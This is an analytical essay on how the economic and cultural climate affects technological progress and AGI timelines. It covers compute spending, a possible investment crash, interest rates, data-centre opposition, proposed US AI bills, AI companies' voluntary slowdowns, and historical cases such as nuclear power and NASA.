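The growth rate in the top row can't last. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's total. Once they use most of that total, their growth will depend on how many chips are produced, and spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year. Forecasters should therefore expect growth in training compute to slow towards the rate in the middle row within a few years, even if the economic climate doesn't change.

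Uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve matters at least as much as the spending path. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of between 5 and 14 months. Across that range, a thousandfold gain would take 3.4 to 7.3 years with flat spending.

The formula also treats the three factors as independent, which they probably aren't. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Suppose algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. Compute grows 2.43 times a year when spending grows 1.7 times a year, but only 1.43 times when spending is flat, which is 40 percent as fast on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms also improve at 40 percent of their old speed, a thousandfold gain takes 8.6 years instead of 3.5. Whether flat spending delays that gain by one year or five depends almost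 entirely on this assumption.

AI systems that help with research could keep progress fast even if spending stopped growing. If they doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, its yearly factor would rise from 3 to 9, and a thousandfold gain would take 2.7 years with flat spending. But these systems also run on expensive chips, so a company short of money could use them less.

### What an investment crash would do

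The AI build-out depends more on the economic climate than it did in 2023, because the companies behind it can no longer pay for all of it from their own earnings. Epoch AI calculated from data up to early 2026 that capital spending at five large companies was growing by 70 percent a year, and the cash from their operations by 23 percent. If those trends continued, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026.

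The forecast was roughly right, though its dates were too late for some companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on capital projects in that quarter than their operations brought in. Epoch AI had expected Alphabet to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta later that year. However, a European fine and unusual inventory costs contributed to Alphabet's result. The companies can borrow or issue shares to cover the difference, but this gives lenders and investors a say in how fast they build.

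Companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October 2026, partly because investors were nervous about AI spending. The companies still planned to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

A collapse in spending would sharply slow the growth of computing power but would not reverse it, unless owners shut down existing data centres that they could no longer afford to run. Suppose capital spending has been growing 1.7 times a year and each dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing power as the year before. If spending kept growing at that rate, total capacity would grow by about 143 percent in the next year. If spending fell by half instead, capacity would still grow by about 42 percent, ignoring old machines that companies retire.

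There are few published estimates of how this would affect AGI timelines. In the closest one, Whitfill and colleagues calculated a four-year delay in AI becoming able to do month-long tasks, but they modelled a gradual slowdown rather than a crash.

Their rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute can also be applied to METR's newer figures, in which time horizons double every 131 days. At that rate, going from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take one working month requires about 4.4 doublings, or 1.6 years. If a crash halved the growth rate of compute, the same progress would take 3.1 years. This delay of a year and a half would matter much more to someone who expects AGI in 2028 than to someone who expects it in 2050.

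The delay would also depend on when the crash came. A company that already had the computers it needed for the last steps to AGI would lose little time, but one that still needed several more generations of data centres could lose many years.

### Interest rates and investors' expectations

Markets may contain a forecast of AGI as well as influencing its date. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, using a standard formula from economics:

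*r* = ρ + θ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. The term ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and both push interest rates up.

Fear of extinction has the same effect, since people have less reason to save for a future that may not happen. In the formula, it acts like a higher ρ. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore argue that long-term real rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly. When they first published this argument in January 2023, rates were low, so they concluded that investors did not expect such AI within about thirty years.

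The effect could be large. For example, if ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1 and growth is 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 3 percent. Suppose AGI arrives in ten years and raises growth to 10 percent a year. Growth over the next thirty years then averages 7.3 percent, and the real rate on a thirty-year bond should be 8.3 percent.

Investors who are unsure whether AGI will arrive would move the interest rate much less. A bond's payout is worth a lot to people if AGI doesn't arrive, because they will be poorer and need the money, and little if it does. The bond's price is an average over both cases, and the case without AGI has much more influence on it.

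| Chance investors give to AGI in ten years | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of AGI. They are poor evidence that investors have ruled it out, because ordinary movements in the bond market could easily hide a difference of 0.3 points.

Some critics say that traders who expect AGI can't easily correct the price, because they might have to hold a losing position for years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that these traders would profit as soon as others agreed with them. Another objection is that if people expect AI to take their jobs and enrich the owners of capital, they may save more, which would lower interest rates.

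The growth may also fail to appear in the statistics. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, points out that much of the value of digital technology reaches people as free or very cheap services. It also finds that American growth has stayed near its trend since 2002, although Ray Kurzweil expected it to speed up. In its model, 5 percent growth in 2027 would still be within the normal range, but even a single quarter at 10 percent would be strong evidence of a change.

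Real rates have risen. The yield on thirty-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds was slightly below zero at the start of 2022 and about 2.5 percent for much of 2025. But the Federal Reserve raised rates steeply in between to fight inflation, and government debt grew. AI companies' borrowing during a boom could also push rates up, whatever investors believed about AGI. An economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed warned that this borrowing could raise the cost of capital for other businesses.

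Comparing rates just before and after AI news avoids some of these problems. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall after a release and stayed lower for weeks. If good new models make investors expect AGI sooner, the simple argument implies that yields should have risen. But there were few releases, and investors may have expected even better models. For now, bond yields are too ambiguous to improve an AGI forecast.

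### Local opposition, bills and a lawsuit

Opposition to AI has most clearly affected data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local campaigns, reported in 2025 that opponents had helped block $18 billion of American projects and delay another $46 billion over about two years. Residents usually object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, so they may be indifferent to AI progress itself.

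A blocked project often moves to another town, and the national totals show little sign of a slowdown. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The cut is under 1 percent of the four companies' combined plans, and Fitzgerald doesn't link it to protests. Local opposition could still become important if it spread to most of the places with enough electricity.

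Congress has moved more slowly than the technology. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer in December 2026, described three major proposals, none of which had become law.

The three are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it at the beginning of 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Several leading forecasters expect AI to have taken over AI research by then.

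Governments can act faster without a new law. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A company loses money when it can't sell a model, but it can keep using the model for its own research.

A court could in principle do more. On 12 November 2026, Claims Journal reported, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. They are seeking a very broad order under laws written for ordinary commercial disputes, so a forecaster should probably give them a low but nonzero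 chance of winning it.

### Slowdowns by the companies themselves

People inside the industry have also asked for restraint. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of capabilities. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had objected to the idea two days earlier.

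On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these steps would achieve. The median estimate is that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

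The waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts the process in which each model helps build the next. Lifland's estimates for it assume the rule stays in force the whole time AI is speeding up its own development.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
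| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Amodei proposed the longer period as a legal requirement for all frontier companies. The estimates for that period are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day waiting period absurdly short and compares it to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour near a cliff in thick fog. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more model generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a decisive level of capability, so the waiting periods would add at most 84 days in total. Lifland also wants far more, beginning with a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international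 slowdown.

National mood would not have helped anyone predict this turn towards restraint, because Americans' concern about AI had been flat for three years when the employees published their statement. Amodei's stated reason was the technology, which he thought had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer of 2026. A forecaster who watched AI capabilities and what the companies' staff said about them would have had a better chance of predicting the turn.

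## What the cases share and why culture is hard to separate from technical trends

National mood predicted neither the speed of AI progress after 2022 nor the companies' turn towards restraint. The table compares that case with the other eight. An indicator counts as fixed beforehand if somebody said what to measure and how to read it before anyone knew the outcome.

| Case | Indicator | Fixed beforehand | Moved first | Beat the trend | Outcome |
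|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English books | Words about progress | No | Before growth sped up, but not before it began | In direction, but sixty years early | Growth sped up after 1810 |
| Children's stories | Achievement themes | Yes, for growth after 1961 | Yes | In the 1950s, but not from 1960 to 1989 | The link disappeared |
| Great Depression | National income, bank failures | No | Yes, but no general slowdown followed | No | Productivity stayed near its earlier trend |
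| Cost of computing | Slumps and wars | No | No | No | Prices fell through every post-war recession |
| Nuclear power | Opinion polls | No | No | No | Reactor orders collapsed in 1975 |
| Nuclear power | Electricity demand, interest rates | No | Yes, by about a year | Yes | Same |
| AI winters | Research budgets | No | Not in the 1980s | No | New methods and faster computers still arrived |
| Long waves and stagnation | A fifty-year cycle, slow growth | Partly | No | No | Deep learning took off in a supposed downswing |
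| AGI forecasts | Backlash, crisis, falling population | Yes | Too early to tell | Not so far | AI development has continued |
| Since 2022 | Public mood | No | No | No | AI improved faster after April 2024 |
| Since 2022 | Investment | No | Rose alongside AI | Unclear | Same |

Electricity demand and interest rates did best, but analysts singled them out after the orders had collapsed.

### What changed and how quickly it mattered

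Economic changes had the quickest clear effects. Reactor orders collapsed about a year after electricity demand weakened, and independent inventors patented less where banks closed during the Depression. Governments can act even faster, as the United States did when it suspended sales of Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

Cultural mood affected growth slowly, if at all. Belief in progress became more common in English books about sixty years before growth sped up. A falling population would also take decades to have a significant effect.

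Public mood can affect technology faster when it changes government spending, but not always in the expected direction. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) describes the public fear that followed the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957. The United States created its space agency, NASA, the next year, and NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 dollars. In the 1980s, fear of Japan brought money into AI. A forecaster who assumed that a frightened country would do less research would have been wrong in both cases.

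### Why some technologies were more exposed

A technology with one main funder is easy to stop. If a single agency pays for a field and has a 20 percent chance of withdrawing, the field has a 20 percent chance of losing all its funding. With five equal funders who decide independently, each with a 20 percent chance of withdrawing, the chance of losing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent, although the average loss is the same in both cases.

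But funders often react to the same events. Weak electricity demand, for example, led many utilities to cancel reactors in the same few years. Chip makers were better protected because their customers had less in common.

The number of countries matters too, because a technology that stops in one can continue in another. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites figures from around 2019 showing 51 reactors under construction worldwide, with only two in the United States and three in western and central Europe. Recent Chinese reactors had taken four to six years to build, while American regulators needed six or seven years just to approve one.

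Licences and large sites give opponents more chances to intervene, and some opponents have money at stake. Makarin and colleagues found that after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, fossil-fuel companies gave more to members of Congress, and their donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. The results are preliminary and don't prove that the donations changed votes, but they suggest that public fear harms a technology more when a rival industry can use it.

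Frontier AI in 2026 is more exposed to the cultural and economic climate than chips were, because it depends on a few companies, their outside investors and large sites. But companies can build blocked data centres elsewhere, and American law doesn't yet require a licence to develop a model.

### Trends that match by accident

Even a close match between culture and technology may not show that they are connected, because any two series with a trend tend to be correlated. The British statistician Udny Yule gave an example in 1926. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate. The correlation was 0.95, but nobody thinks that church weddings raised the death rate.

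Here is a smaller, invented example with cafés in one town and the battery life of a phone made in another country.

| Year | Cafés | Change | Battery life, hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 20 | |
| 2 | 13 | +3 | 24 | +4 |
| 3 | 14 | +1 | 28 | +4 |
| 4 | 17 | +3 | 30 | +2 |
| 5 | 18 | +1 | 32 | +2 |

The correlation between the number of cafés and battery life is 0.98, but the correlation between their yearly changes is exactly zero. Battery life did not tend to improve more in years when the number of cafés grew more.

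Series without a steady trend can also cause this problem. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series that move up or down by a random amount at each step. The usual statistical test wrongly found a link in about three-quarters of the pairs. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the cost of a technology follows a random walk with a trend, so a mood index that also drifts could easily appear to explain the cost.

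The match between American schoolbooks and patents may be an accident of this kind. Comparing changes instead of levels would be a stricter test, but the record is too short for that. Such a test could also miss a real effect, since a cultural change that takes decades to work might not show up in short-term changes.

Several possible causes can also follow the same trend. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, show that American productivity growth and public investment in research both slowed after the late 1960s. But companies' research capital and public infrastructure also grew faster before the 1970s than afterward, so the timing alone cannot show which of the three mattered.

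### Delays, copying and constant cultures

A researcher who chooses the delay after seeing the data has many chances to find a match. Supporters of Mokyr can point to the sixty years between 1750 and 1810, but his theory did not specify that delay. Other studies link optimism or innovation to growth after very different delays. *Do Mood Swings Drive Business Cycles and Is It Rational?* finds that American productivity rises 8 to 10 quarters after a bout of optimism, while Silverberg found that innovations predicted productivity growth 20 to 30 years later.

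Suppose a researcher tries twenty delays and each has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Tests of neighbouring delays overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

Adding countries helps less than it seems, because countries copy one another. The British and American computing programmes of the 1980s were largely responses to Japan's, so the three are closer to one episode than to three. A standard formula shows how much information is lost when researchers estimate an average from countries that resemble one another:

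effective number of countries = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of countries and *ρ* is the typical correlation between any two of them. With 30 countries and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 30/9.7, so the 30 countries carry about as much information as three independent ones.

Many measures of culture also hardly change over time. *The Impact of National Culture on Innovation* (Lee, Chernikov and colleagues, 2022) compared countries' innovation scores in 2007, 2009, 2019 and 2021 with Geert Hofstede's ratings of national culture, such as how far people accept hierarchy. Broadly the same cultural traits mattered each time, before and after two crises. Such ratings may help explain why one country innovates more than another, but a rating that stays the same cannot explain why a country speeds up in a particular year. Similarly, American worry about AI cannot explain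 why AI progress sped up after August 2023, because it hardly changed over that period.

Studies of individuals can address some problems of cause and effect, but not timing. In *Religiosity and Innovation Attitudes*, Buyukyazici and Serti (2022) used European surveys from 2002 to 2016. Because a person's other attitudes might influence their religiosity, the researchers predicted it from the religiosity of similar people in other countries with the same main denomination. More religious people were more attached to rules and traditions. Religiosity was also linked to creativity in a simple comparison, but not under the stricter method. The study measured attitudes rather than inventions, so it is unclear how much the results matter for technology.

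### Memorable failures

People remember technologies that failed dramatically more readily than those that survived a hostile period, and they tend to blame the most dramatic event for the failure. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* argues that the disaster was only one reason nuclear power is hard to sell.

Makarin and colleagues give Chernobyl a larger role. They find that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell immediately and permanently after 1986, mainly in democracies. They also note that American nuclear power had kept growing after the Three Mile Island accident. An earlier summary by Qian (2023), *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies.

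But the number of working plants lags years behind orders. In about 1973, American utilities ordered the last reactors that they would eventually complete. Reactors of that generation often took 12 to 17 years to build, so one ordered in 1973 would have opened between 1985 and 1990. Growth in the number of American plants would therefore have ended at about the time of Chernobyl even without the disaster. Chernobyl may well have lengthened delays and discouraged new orders, especially outside the United States, but its date makes it look more important to the American decline than it was.

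### Changes in government research funding

The best way to separate climate from technology would be to change one at random while holding the other fixed. Economists can't do that, but they can look for changes in funding that had little to do with the state of the economy or the promise of the research.

Fieldhouse and Mertens examined the budgets of five American agencies that account for about 90 percent of federal research spending. They found 257 large changes between 1947 and 2019 and read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reason for each. They set aside 46 changes that were responses to the economy, such as stimulus spending in 2009. The rest had other motives, such as the race to the moon or the "war on cancer".

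For each delay they then estimated an equation of this form:

outcome *h* quarters later = *γₕ* × funding change now + effects of past conditions + error

The number *γₕ* is the effect of the funding after *h* quarters. The paper repeats the estimate for every delay up to 15 years and reports all the results, which avoids choosing one convenient delay. The table gives the effects of a rise in civilian research funding large enough to increase the government's total stock of research by 1 percent.

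| Measure | Effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | up to 0.5% more | 3–8 years |
| New doctorates in science and engineering | over 1% more | about 10 years |
| Patents, weighted by economic value | up to 2% more | 7–13 years |
| Productivity (TFP) of businesses | about 0.2% higher | 8–15 years |

The order makes sense, since researchers come before patents and patents before productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that government-funded civilian research accounts for at least a fifth of business TFP growth since the Second World War. If the same delays hold, a change in federal funding in 2026 would affect productivity mainly between 2034 and 2041.

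They found no lasting productivity gain from military research. Much of that work is secret, and more of the money goes to developing products than to basic research. The finding is an average over all military research, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that military money helped start electronic computing and AI.

The main weakness is that a funding change unrelated to the economy may still be related to technical promise. Congress might fund genetics because geneticists are close to a breakthrough that would have raised productivity anyway. Fieldhouse and Mertens allow for this by including past productivity and the share prices of high-tech, manufacturing and health companies, but these can only reflect promise that investors had noticed. Their 74 years of data also contain fewer than five separate 15-year periods. The result held in many other checks, including one that left out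 NASA, whose budget changes were among the largest.

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* addresses technical promise more directly. It studies sudden, temporary cuts of at least 40 percent in federal funding for narrow research fields, and presents evidence that these cuts were unrelated to each field's technical opportunities. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, the researchers found that such cuts reduce publications and the number of high-tech start-ups.

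### Interest rates

The economic climate outside government budgets also affects research. Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, studied changes in American interest rates from 1969 to 2007. The Federal Reserve usually changes rates in response to the economy, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of the rate change with the effect of the boom or slump that prompted it. Ma and Zimmermann therefore used only the part of each change that economic conditions did not explain.

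In the one to three years after an unexpected rise of one percentage point, research spending fell by 1 to 3 percent and venture capital, which funds young companies, fell by about 25 percent. Patents in important technologies fell by up to 9 percent within two to four years. The venture capital estimate is imprecise because this kind of investment varies so much.

Ma and Zimmermann calculate that the fall in innovation could leave productivity 0.5 percent lower five years later. They estimated this loss indirectly, by combining their results with another study's estimate of how innovation affects productivity. The fall in innovation may also be temporary. A chart in NBER's *Monetary Policy, Interest Rates, and Innovation Spending* shows a drop of nearly 10 percent after two years that has almost disappeared after six.

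Weak demand and lack of finance both seem to matter. Research and patenting fell more in industries that depend heavily on the business cycle. Large public companies also patented less, although many had enough cash to continue, which suggests they expected fewer customers. Investors cut funding for very young companies with nothing yet to sell, which suggests they had become less willing to take risks.

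The results apply to ordinary times, and Ma and Zimmermann doubt that a bad economy can stop a major technological wave. Electrification continued through the financial panics of 1893 and 1907, and computing through the high inflation and interest rates of the 1970s. After rates rose in 2022, venture capital fell by about 30 percent a year, as their estimates suggest. But investment in generative AI recovered in 2023, largely because Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI. A forecast based on interest rates would have predicted the overall fall in start-up funding but missed the recovery in generative AI, the field that was advancing fastest.

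### The space race

Kantor and Whalley asked whether NASA's spending made American industry more productive. NASA chose companies that already had promising technology, so comparing places that received money with places that didn't would be misleading. They used a three-step method instead.

1. They used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that a space race required.
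2. They searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already worked on those technologies.
3. They compared these industries with others from 1947 to 1992, before and after the space race began.

The researchers used Soviet technology to make a list that did not depend on NASA's own choices. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the space race, which supports the comparison.

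In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the study, Kantor says that the favoured industries grew about 35 to 50 percent relative to others. But they did not become much more productive, and the benefits did not spread to other industries or neighbouring counties. The effects were not much larger by the early 1990s, so a long delay cannot easily explain the result. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents of output.

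That last figure has changed a lot since the 2023 working paper, which put it at $1.60 per dollar. The published version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley 2025) describes the economic effects as only modest. Both versions found little sign of wider productivity gains, so that finding is more reliable than any particular figure for output.

Fieldhouse and Mertens, however, found that increases in NASA's budget alone raised national productivity about as much as other civilian research did. The methods can give different answers because a comparison between counties misses any benefit that reaches all of them equally. If NASA's work improved computers everywhere, for example, national productivity would rise without widening the gap between counties. The county study also leaves out NASA's spending at universities and in its own laboratories. A national estimate, though, can mistakenly include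 the effects of other things that happened in the same years. The county study is better evidence about NASA's contractors, but it can't rule out wider gains from the programme.

### Evidence on mood

Comparable evidence on national mood is scarcer because no one sets the mood and records the decision, as governments do with budgets. Mood usually changes across a whole country at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The events that change mood, such as wars and recessions, also change research funding directly.

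Elections partly solve this problem, because they cheer some people and depress others in the same economy. In *Political Sentiment and Innovation*, Engelberg, Lu and colleagues (2023) matched 380,000 American inventors to voter records and studied the elections of Barack Obama in 2008 and Donald Trump in 2016. Patenting by Democrats and Republicans followed similar patterns before each election and for the first year after it, then diverged in the second. By the third year, Democrats' chance of patenting relative to Republicans' had risen 2 percent after Obama's victory and fallen 3.8 percent after Trump's.

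Changes in government policy could produce the same pattern, for instance if Trump favoured industries that employ more Republicans. But the gap remained among politically active inventors when Engelberg and colleagues compared people in the same company at the same time. It was also larger among inventors who voted often. This is the best available evidence that mood affects invention, though mood here includes what people expected from the economy.

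The gap in patenting between Democrats and Republicans is much weaker evidence about the national pace of progress, because one party's gain can cancel the other's loss. Suppose 60 percent of inventors are Democrats, 40 percent are Republicans, and both groups normally patent at the same rate. The 3.8 percent gap after 2016 could then correspond to several different changes in total patenting.

| Who changed | Effect on all patenting |
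|---|---|
| Only Democrats, who patented less | −2.3% |
| Both groups equally | −0.4% |
| Only Republicans, who patented more | +1.5% |

The averages changed for both groups, so the true effect was probably small. The losing side's patents also received relatively more citations, which suggests these inventors mostly dropped weaker ideas. Mood may influence the direction of technological progress more than its overall pace. For example, after 2008, patenting grew faster in fields with many Democrats, such as biotechnology, than in fields with many Republicans, such as weapons.

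Country-level studies disagree about whether confidence drives growth. Constantinides, Montone and colleagues (2025), in *Sentiment, productivity, and economic growth*, found that from 1975 to 2019 higher consumer confidence was followed by higher productivity in smaller or less advanced economies, but not in the large advanced economies of the G7. The effect was stronger where companies had more trouble raising money, perhaps because optimistic investors buy shares, which funds research. Turgut (2025), in *Sentiment shocks, productivity, and long‐run growth*, finds that confidence permanently raises output in the United States, mainly through research spending. Barsky and Sims instead found that American optimism mostly reflects news of productivity gains already coming. The conclusion for the United States still depends on how researchers separate optimism from good information.

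Other studies use events that affect mood but have no obvious connection with technology. *In the mood for creativity*, by Chen, Hsu and colleagues, links sunny weather to patents of higher value, but not to more patents. *Sentimental Business Cycles*, by Ravn, Pappa and Lagerborg, uses mass shootings to isolate falls in consumer confidence and finds that these cause job losses, but it doesn't measure invention. The effects of a few sunny days are also a poor guide to the effects of ten years of national pessimism.

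Even the effects found among inventors would be hard to detect in a forecast. If a gloomy decade slowed an entire field's progress by 4 percent, about the gap between Democratic and Republican inventors after 2016, ten years of progress would take about ten years and five months. The typical error in a ten-year forecast of transistor prices is already about 2.4 years.
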